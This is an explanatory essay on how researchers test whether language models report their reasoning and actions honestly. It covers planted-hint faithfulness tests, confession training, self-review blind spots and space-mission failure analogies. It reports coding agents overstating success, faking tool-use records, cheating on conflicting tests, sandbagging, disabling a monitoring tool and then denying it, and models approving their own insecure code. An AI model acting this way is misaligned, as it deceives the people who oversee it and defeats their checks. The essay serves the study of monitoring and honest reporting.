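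Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that the other explanations can account for much of the apparent introspection. How much this weakens the case for introspection depends on how likely one thought it was beforehand. Shiller argues that nobody should assume that current training produces introspection, and on that view, results that other explanations fit equally well give little reason to believe in it. Someone who already thought introspection likely could consider the same results merely inconclusive, and Shiller agrees that there is no definite answer yet.

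The models most likely to introspect are also the hardest to check, because only the companies that own them can inject concepts into them. Shiller therefore puts the burden on researchers inside those companies to show that their models differ from the open ones. For Claude, they could start by repeating Lindsey's control questions and publishing the scores for "yes" and "no" as well as the answers. Outsiders can do some of the checking, because Singh and colleagues' obsession prompt changes only the text. Anyone with a chatbot account could measure how often such a prompt leads a model to report an injection that never happened.

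## How to check a model's account of its reasons and actions

People ask a language model why it gave an answer or whether it did what they told it to do, but few ask about its activations. Researchers check the model's account by setting up a case where they already know the true cause or action, then comparing that with what the model reports. They usually introduce the cause themselves when checking reasons, and keep a record of what the model did when checking actions.

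### A method the network did not use

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One was approximate, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had learned to describe addition from text that people wrote. Nothing in training forced that description to match its own method of adding, which came from changes to its weights that nobody designed. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the model gave a reason that would have been plausible for anyone.

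That mismatch did no harm, but another one could have. The researchers set a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, and told it that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. Its working looked like a calculation, but the model had derived it from the person's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to fit. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model found the right value whatever they suggested.

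### Planting a hint in the question

Tracing a network's computation is slow, and for most commercial models only the developer can do it. Changing the suspected cause and watching the answer needs no access to the network, so most studies use that approach to test written reasoning, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. They call the reasoning faithful if it acknowledges what actually influenced the answer. A typical test has four steps:

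1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those cases acknowledge the hint in the written reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models whose written explanations never mentioned those cues. In 2025, an Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen applied the approach to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The team also trained models with reinforcement learning in settings where exploiting a hint could earn reward. The models learned to exploit the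 hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

More recent rates are higher and vary widely by model and by kind of hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate well. Models acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 54% of those attributed to a professor, and 36% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before.

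When researchers repeated the Anthropic test on 30 models in 2026, every model still followed some wrong hints. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because it believed its newer models hardly used the hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. Some of these omissions may come from OpenAI's practice of showing users only a summary of the reasoning. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. This makes bad influences harder to catch, because users are also less likely to notice one when the answer looks right.

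Some of these differences come from how the rates were measured. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's 39%, and suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may explain the gap. In the 30-model test, Claude 3 Opus and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus's grades gave a rate close to Anthropic's figure, while Opus 4.8's gave a much higher one.

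Chance also affects the count of switches. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 120 of 600 questions. When asked again without a hint, it changes its answer on 60 questions, spread evenly over the three other options, so about 20 of the 120 switches would have happened anyway and the hint caused only about 100. If the model acknowledges the hint in 60 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 60%, not 50%. The Anthropic team corrected for this, but the correction fails when the hint is right, because a model that reconsiders tends to choose the right answer. Claude Opus 4.1 corrected about 31% of its wrong answers when simply asked again.

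*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and that mentioning the hint doesn't prove it had an influence. A model might give the argument that led to its answer but leave out the professor's remark that made it look for one. This distinction matters for understanding how the model reasons, but it matters less to a user who wants to know whether the professor's opinion changed the answer. The user can find that out by deleting the remark and asking again in a new conversation.

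Most users read only the final answer, which is less likely than the reasoning to mention what influenced it. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts and 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the admission, but they may also have left out the hint because the multiple-choice questions didn't ask about it. Asking the models afterwards what had influenced their answers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

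### Reports of trained preferences

In ordinary use, a model can often guess a plausible explanation of its behaviour from common sense. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) made guessing harder by training models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. They trained some models to take risks and others to avoid them, then asked the models about themselves without showing them any examples. The models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

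In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to state numerical weights instead of a general tendency. The model chose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Each person had five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height, and the model was trained on 50 of each person's choices. The researchers then used 50 new choices the model made for each person to infer the weights it had actually learned. The correlation between the stated and actual weights was 0.54.

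This is stronger evidence than an ordinary explanation because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the model could not have guessed his preference from common sense. It also could not have inferred the weights from its earlier choices, because it reported the weights in separate conversations. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights.

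The researchers then trained the model to report correctly for half of the imaginary people and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. Training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 new characters whose preferences GPT-4o had never learned from examples. This result is less conclusive because the model's ideas about what a character would want are probably fairly conventional, so an outsider might guess many of them.

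Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still be repeating something it learned about its preferences in training, rather than reading its weights as it chooses. Betley's result allows the same explanation, since a model that learns to take risks may also learn to describe itself as a risk-taker. Such a report is accurate only until the state changes, like a temperature display stuck at 4 °C. A researcher could test for a live reading by altering the model's activations, without further training, so that it weights ceiling height differently for a single choice, and then checking whether its report changes too.

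### Comparing reports with the work itself

Many programmers now give whole tasks to coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) and read only the final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Readers who had only the report could recover about a fifth of the action log. Neither figure was lower in sessions that later needed correction, so a sparse report did not indicate that something had gone wrong. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

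Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real projects against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69% overstated success. One agent made an edit to repair a database with missing tables and reported that the edit ensured the tables would exist, but it had not established that the edit worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

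Claims of success are less reliable than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few cases, the true rate of mistaken admissions could still be as high as 13%, but a difference is plausible because an agent can detect a fault from one failed test, while ruling out faults requires checking everything.

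Checking a model's account against the record of its actions has to include what the model disclosed. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small Qwen model programming tasks that were impossible because one test contradicted the others. A label based only on the model's actions counted nine early runs as false claims of completion, but in all nine the model had edited the contradictory test and openly reported doing so. The record also has to be one the agent can't alter. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation into an intrusion by AI agents at the company Hugging Face, in which about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of tool use.

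### Training a model to confess

A developer can also try to train honest reporting directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a confession, on request, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward for its answer.

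*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding honest confessions might work even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. In its confession, the model could lie, which might again fool the judge half of the time, or it could admit the cheating and point to the line of code that did it. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half of the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

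OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at spotting errors in the main answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

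Across a set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model had an average 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. Read literally, this figure is a share of all runs, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it broke an instruction in half of the runs, it failed to confess about 9% of the violations; if it did so in a tenth, it failed to confess 44%. OpenAI gives no matching average for false confessions, but attributes most errors of both kinds to honest confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

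False confessions can outnumber true ones when violations are rare. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about traits that nobody had deliberately trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A few admissions may have been true, because ordinary models do invent citations. False confessions can also be detailed. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted fault confessed to specific goals, such as maximising user engagement. The details largely followed the wording of the question.

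If a model breaks a rule in 5 of 100 runs, it might confess in 90% of those 5. If it also confesses falsely in 20% of the other 95 runs, only about 19% of its confessions are true. If it confesses falsely in 2.5% of them, about 65% are true.

The argument for confessions also holds better for admissions than for denials. A judge can easily check the statement "I tricked the grader, and this is the line that did it". Checking "I followed every instruction" takes as much work as checking the original answer, so a false denial can earn full reward if the judge misses the fault. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer every question honestly but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning can reveal such problems. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, an outside monitor did worse with the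 confession than with the reasoning, though the confession helped in some cases.

The same researchers later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to admit that it had failed an objective as a result, instead of only expressing doubt. But its results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In that test, the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It usually admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't give the threshold as the reason, and a record of its actions can't show that motive.

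Small models can also learn to confess. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the main result with a model of about 8 billion weights. Its confessions stayed honest when instructions pressed it to lie, except under an explicit jailbreak (a prompt written to override a model's training). The confessions also depended heavily on how well the model could check its own work.

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's main answers, so it could affect those answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches on only for the report. This protects the main model's performance, but it doesn't give the reporter any information that the network lacks.

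### Missing information or a trained silence

A log can prove a model's report false, but it can't establish why the model gave it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case OpenAI disclosed that October, in which an agent falsely denied having removed a monitoring tool. The agent may have lost track of what it did, or it may have learned in training that denials are rewarded more than admissions.

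Researchers can separate these causes by changing the available information and the cost of an admission one at a time:

| Test | If the model lacks the information | If training taught it not to report |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the fact in its reasoning or activations | No trace | A trace that is missing from the report |
| Give it the evidence | The report improves | Little change |
| Ask in a way that makes admission cost nothing | Little change | The report improves |

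The first test often shows that the model had the information. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on a task whose tests conflicted with its instructions. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 34%, the agent recognised it but gave the user a report that omitted it or was misleading. Finding no trace in the reasoning would prove less, because a model may not write everything down. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a probe of the model's activations, applied before the model had written any reasoning, predicted hint use as well as a monitor that read all of the reasoning did.

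Agents often disclose such conflicts, but less often when they have cheated. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions and estimates that agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of reports when they had not cheated and 51% when they had. The disclosure rate in honest episodes was higher for versions released from July 2026 onwards. A developer who measured disclosure only in honest episodes would overestimate it for episodes with cheating, where it matters most.

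Feng, Goodman and colleagues tried the second test in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study from Stanford and Anthropic. They took a small Qwen model that already tended to report failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. Some of its failed answers then ended without an admission. Admissions became more consistent across training runs when the researchers inserted the blank line that usually came before one, but not when they inserted a message that a checker had found the answer wrong. In this task, the model's reports depended more on the layout of the text than on evidence of failure. On a different kind of puzzle, the problem came earlier, because the model rarely checked its answers until the researchers added examples of checking to its training.

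A third possibility is that nothing had taught the model either to report its failures or to stay silent. Feng and colleagues repeated the training 20 times. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even tiny differences in how the hardware rounded numbers could move the share admitted from 19% to 85%. The model's use of a polite phrase unrelated to failure varied just as widely when training didn't specify when to use it, but became almost perfectly consistent when training tied the phrase to a clear cue. An evaluator who tests one version of a model for honest reporting therefore can't assume that a retrained version will behave the same way, even if it solves the same share of problems.

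Rewarding success can also unintentionally discourage admissions, because they appear only in failed attempts and the training algorithm lowers the probability of everything in those attempts. When Feng and colleagues exempted admissions from this penalty in three pairs of runs, disclosure rose by an average of 19 percentage points. The exemption did not reliably make the runs more alike.

The third test is to ask a model about AI assistants in general instead of about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in various situations and compared their answers with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about assistants in general, which suggests that the models had been avoiding an admission about themselves. But the correlation rose only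 to 0.16, so the models were still almost as poor at telling which situations would lead them to misbehave. They seem to have been both reluctant to admit harmful behaviour and poor at predicting it, and rewarding candour would probably have fixed only the reluctance.

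## How self-diagnosis fails without raising an alarm

In a silent failure, the system either never detects the fault or detects it without the information reaching anyone. Training a model to be candid helps only if it has detected the fault. Remote Agent stalled while its telemetry looked healthy, a controller can mask a leak by speeding up a pump, and in Qwen the signs of an injected concept faded in the last layers before the answer. Accident inquiries and recent tests of language models show several other kinds of silent failure, and a check that catches one kind can miss the others.

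### The diagnoser shares the fault

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, says the flight was normal for 36 seconds, until both inertial reference systems failed together. These units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane carried two so that one could take over if the other failed.

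Both units ran the same software, written for the earlier Ariane 4. It converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which built up much faster on Ariane 5, so it became too large to convert. *The Ariane 5 Failure* explains that the program handled this error for some other conversions but not for this one, so the unit halted, as its requirements specified. Halting is sensible after a random hardware failure, because the other unit is probably fine, but here the backup had received the same data and had halted for the same reason a moment earlier.

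The active unit did report its failure by sending a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, but the computer could not distinguish the pattern from flight data. It therefore calculated a large deviation from the planned path and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

If each unit failed independently on one flight in 1,000, both would fail on one flight in a million. But with the same bug and the same data, both fail whenever one does, so the rate is still one in 1,000. The units' record on Ariane 4 would not have revealed this, but a simulated Ariane 5 flight would have. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete tests with realistic input data before any mission, and says that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data.

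A language model that reviews its own answer is much like the backup unit, because the same weights produce the answer and the review. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the error was answering 3 to 1 + 1. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there without correcting it.

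Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot", calculated by dividing a model's accuracy after an error in its own text by its accuracy after the same error in the user's text, then subtracting the result from 1. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 28% of those in its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to fix the errors, since they fixed the same ones in the user's text.

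Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, most of which are polished answers without words such as "wait" or "hold on". Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

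When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had easily recognised planted errors once they checked, but they missed most of these natural ones whether the errors were presented as their own or as someone else's. In some of those cases the model probably lacked the knowledge to see the mistake, so a fresh copy would miss it too, just as Ariane's second unit failed in the same way as the first.

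Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much checking helps when a program discards every answer the checker rejects and tries again. They defined the gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that are right without checking. If a model solves 60% of problems and 66% of the answers it accepts are right, the gain is 6 percentage points. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a checker from a different model family. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted its own wrong answers.

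The gain is small partly because Qwen3 models already check themselves while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the models' outputs. Another round therefore has fewer errors left to find, and those are the ones the first check failed to correct.

A developer can look for shared blind spots by planting known errors and comparing what each checker finds. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's best model, so that model may have been the better reviewer. The records of the same-model reviews are also less reliable. Song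 excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

### The software rejects correct readings

On 26 April 2023, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, reports that the laser rangefinder measured the change correctly. But the software rejected any altitude too far from its own estimate, and it ignored the sensor from then on. ispace (2023) found that the software's altitude estimate reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second for touchdown, and at that speed the remaining descent would have taken well over an hour. It ran out of fuel and fell.

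ispace had included the filter to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. It had also moved the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route.

Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up in 2016 after its software made the same kind of mistake more slowly. Hitomi had gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning and a star tracker to measure where it was pointing. Gyroscope readings contain a small, steady error that adds up over time, so the software estimated the error from the star tracker's readings and subtracted it. After each large turn, the software reset this estimate, which jumped to a high value for a few minutes until new star tracker readings brought it down. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the Japanese space agency's inquiry, reconstructs what happened on 26 March, partly from telemetry and partly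 from simulation:

| Japan time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | Hitomi begins turning towards a new target. A ground station in Japan receives normal readings until 03:13. |
| 03:22 | The turn ends while Hitomi is out of contact. The Earth is blocking the star tracker's view. |
| 04:10 | The star tracker starts working and the software resets its error estimate. The tracker drops out almost at once, leaving the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. |
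| 04:14 | The tracker recovers. Its readings now differ from the software's calculated orientation by more than 1 degree, so the software rejects them. To cancel a rotation that does not exist, the reaction wheels set Hitomi turning at about 21.7 degrees an hour. |
| 05:49 | A station in Spain receives telemetry showing the wrong orientation, low power and unusual temperatures. |
| 07:31 | The same station again receives an abnormal orientation and unusual temperatures. |
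| 09:52 | A station in Australia receives similar telemetry. The wheels have stored 112 units of momentum, close to their limit of 120. |
| About 10:08 | The wheels pass the limit, and the software switches to thrusters, which make Hitomi spin faster. |
| 10:37 | By JAXA's estimate, this is when parts of the satellite break off, probably including both solar panels. |

A false rotation of 21.7 degrees an hour adds up to 1 degree in less than three minutes, and the star tracker was out for about four minutes. If the tracker had recovered a little sooner, the software would probably have accepted its readings and corrected the estimate, as it had after earlier turns.

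Hitomi also had a Sun sensor, which could have shown that the solar panels were turning away from the Sun. The designers did not use it to check the Sun's position because it was accurate over a narrower range of angles than Hitomi used in normal operation, and they feared needless interruptions to observing. Instead, the software checked the Sun's position against its own calculated orientation. That calculation contained the error, so the check always passed.

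For more than four hours before the thrusters fired, the telemetry contained evidence that something was wrong. The satellite also transmitted a count of how long the software had gone without using the star tracker. The project had decided to have people on the ground watch this count rather than build in an automatic response, but nobody had clearly told them what to do. The satellite cost ¥31 billion (US$286 million), according to Scientific American.

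A large difference between a reading and an estimate means that at least one of them is wrong, and Livingstone would have kept both possibilities as candidates. The filters on Hitomi and the lander always treated the sensor as wrong. This is reasonable for a single wild reading, but if a sensor gives an isolated bad reading 1% of the time, ten in a row would happen by chance once in 10²⁰ sets of ten. A long disagreement therefore points to a wrong estimate or a broken sensor, and the software needs a third source of evidence to tell which. JAXA recommends that software should not keep rejecting a star tracker for long, and that it should check the Sun sensor or the power supply when the tracker and the estimate disagree.

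No one can point to such a filter in language models, but their reports can also fail to respond to good evidence. In the puzzle experiments by Feng and colleagues, telling a small Qwen model that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make its admissions more consistent. The comparison is loose, because the model may have processed the message without changing what it wrote.

An evaluator can test for the problem by giving a model true evidence against its answer and counting how often the answer or the report changes. The test should also include false evidence, because a model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged would pass on true evidence alone and still be useless. A lander that trusted every sensor reading would likewise crash if its altimeter broke.

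### The fault is not on the list

Another wrong diagnosis caused Hitomi to switch to thrusters at about 10:08. The software had a rule that too much momentum in the wheels meant a fault in wheel control. The wheels were working, but momentum was building up in them. The software used the satellite's orientation to control the magnetic coils that normally remove momentum, and its estimate of that orientation was wrong. It had no rule for this error, so it reported the fault on its list that had the same symptom.

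The satellite could have survived the wrong diagnosis. It was designed to respond to a wheel fault by entering a safe mode, in which the thrusters would stop the rotation and the satellite would use its Sun sensor to find the Sun. That would have worked for the real fault too. But a month earlier, an operator preparing new thruster settings had entered some negative numbers that should have been positive, and nobody had checked the result in the simulator. JAXA found that with these settings the thrusters kept accelerating the satellite in one direction.

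An observer could have doubted the diagnosis because it did not explain all the readings. A wheel fault might explain the stored momentum, but not why power was falling while the software still calculated that the satellite was pointing correctly.

Singh and colleagues' obsession prompt had the same effect on language models. When models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they reported an injection, although the true cause was manipulation through the text. Adding that cause to the possible answers did not solve the problem.

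A system therefore needs an "unknown" or "other" option, but an evaluator also has to check whether the system uses it. This requires including some faults that the designers did not list and counting how many of them the system calls unknown, how many it gives a listed name and how many it misses. Livingstone 2's tests on Earth Observing One included no such faults.

### The hardware computes wrongly

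A processor with a manufacturing defect or a worn circuit can return a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes add extra bits to stored data so that the hardware can detect changes, but they do not catch arithmetic errors, because the extra bits are computed from the result after it is already wrong.

Silent corruption is rare on any one machine but common across a data centre. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis that found it in about 1 in 1,000 of the company's machines. It also gives an expected rate of one corruption every one to two weeks for large AI training runs. Google engineers reported in 2021 finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines.

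Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, or about 2,000 machines with eight processors each. If 1 machine in 1,000 is prone to silent errors, a cluster of that size would contain two such machines on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 13%. The same training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Those faults stopped the work and people could find them, whereas a silent error lets the run continue.

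The damage from a single-bit error depends on which bit changes. In the usual 32-bit format, changing the last bit of 0.5 alters it by about 0.00000006. Changing the most important bit of its exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits, which will probably ruin the calculation and be noticed. The small error is harder to find, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that minor deviations can compound over billions of updates during training. It also notes that a permanent fault may cause errors only intermittently, so a damaged chip can pass a test and fail later.

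Engineers often imitate these faults by flipping one bit at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a commercial graphics processor, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit changes were a minority of the bit flips, and some faults instead replaced the result with zero, infinity or a code meaning "not a number". A detector that performs well on single flips may do much worse on real defects.

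*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that a fault in one processor can seriously damage a training run, but its experiments used only a single processor. In a cluster, the machines combine their updates, so an error could spread to all of them or shrink when averaged with correct results. The experiments do not show which is more common.

Sudden jumps in the training error can be a sign of faulty hardware, but bad data and poor training settings also cause them. A better sign is two machines giving different results for a calculation that should match, which operators can check for by repeating a sample of the work on other machines. Asking the finished model whether its training went wrong would almost certainly be useless, since nothing in training links a corrupted weight to words that describe it.

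### The judge favours its own work

JAXA's inquiry also concluded that Hitomi's project managers gave too little attention to safety. The decisions not to use the Sun sensor and not to respond automatically to rejected readings both protected observing time. The managers were responsible for the scientific results as well as for managing the satellite's development, and JAXA has since required different people to hold the two jobs.

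Language models can judge the same work differently depending on whether it appears to be theirs. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models by having them rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or straight after producing them. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when a model rated its code in the same reply, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next reply. The separation got worse because ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code.

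The 0.99 is no reason to expect similar accuracy on harder work. On the difficult programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, models did little better than chance at judging finished code, so Khullar and colleagues' code was probably much easier to judge.

The effect on safety decisions was larger. In one test, comments hidden in the code told the model to write something insecure, and the model complied. It was then up to five times as likely to approve the insecure code when that code appeared as its own. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 out of 10 after leaking them itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

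The bias depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had just produced the work. Telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect. Most tests of monitoring use fixed examples written by other models or people, so they miss much of this bias. A developer who sets an approval threshold from such a test will approve more bad work than expected.

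A related bias leads models to prefer their own work to someone else's. One explanation is that models give higher ratings to text they find predictable, and their own text always is. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the preference and could make it worse.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This might be favouritism or poor judgement. A model that cannot tell what makes an analysis good will write a weaker one and then overrate it, regardless of who wrote it. Asking the model to compare the human work with a different model's work that is as weak as its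 own would help to distinguish these explanations. If it still prefers the weaker work, favouritism is not needed to explain the result.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test where self-assessment would have been a poor guide. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

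### Where machines and language models differ

The comparison works best for corrupted hardware, because language models run on the same kind of chips as other computer systems. It is weakest for a model's preference for its own work, because an inertial unit has no such preference and the closest engineering example involves the people who designed the satellite.

Ariane's two units gave the same wrong result because they ran the same program on nearly the same data. A language model's output can differ between runs, and even one added word can lead it to detect an error. A model reviewing its own work therefore has a better chance of catching errors than Ariane's paired units had, at least when the errors vary between runs or the model would detect them in someone else's text. Self-review is also less predictable, because the same change of wording may help one model and harm another.

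JAXA traced the loss of Hitomi to a 1-degree limit that someone had chosen for reasons colleagues remembered, and it published its findings within eleven weeks. Engineers can now look for a similar limit in the next satellite's software. By contrast, no one chose the conditions under which a language model ignores a correction. Tsui found a pattern in the activations of two small models that affected whether they corrected themselves, and changing it made them do so more often, but a different model may need a new investigation.

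A machine's physical state is also easier to establish than the quality of research. The lander was either on the ground or 5 kilometres above it. To show that a model has overrated its own research, an evaluator must first show that the other work was better, and competent people may disagree about that.

### Signs and tests for each route

| Route | Cases | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnoser shares the fault | Ariane 501; a model reviewing its own answer | Both copies fail, or miss the same error, on the same input | Plant errors under realistic conditions and compare what each checker misses |
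| The software rejects correct readings | Hitomi and the ispace lander; loosely, a model whose report ignores a checker | A long run of rejected readings that other evidence supports | Simulate a wrong estimate with a working sensor; give a model both true and false corrections |
| The fault is not on the list | Hitomi's full wheels; models offered only "injection" or "nothing" | Readings that the reported fault does not explain | Include unlisted faults and count how many the system calls "unknown" |
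| The hardware computes wrongly | Faulty processors in data centres; corrupted training runs | Different results from two machines doing the same calculation | Repeat a sample of the work on other machines |
| The judge favours its own work | Hitomi's project managers; models approving their own code | A higher rating when the work appears as the judge's own | Have the model rate work it has just produced, then rate it again in a new conversation |

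## How to decide whether a separate monitor is needed

A separate monitor checks a system from outside, using its own evidence or mechanism. It costs money, raises false alarms and can break down, so it is worth having only if it catches enough of the faults that the system's own report misses. Whether it does depends on how accurate the monitor is and how often it fails on the same occasions as the system.

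### Units that test each other

In the 1960s, engineers expected future computers to consist of many units that could test one another. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out when such tests can identify the faulty units. They assumed that a working unit's test results are always right, while a faulty unit's may be right or wrong.

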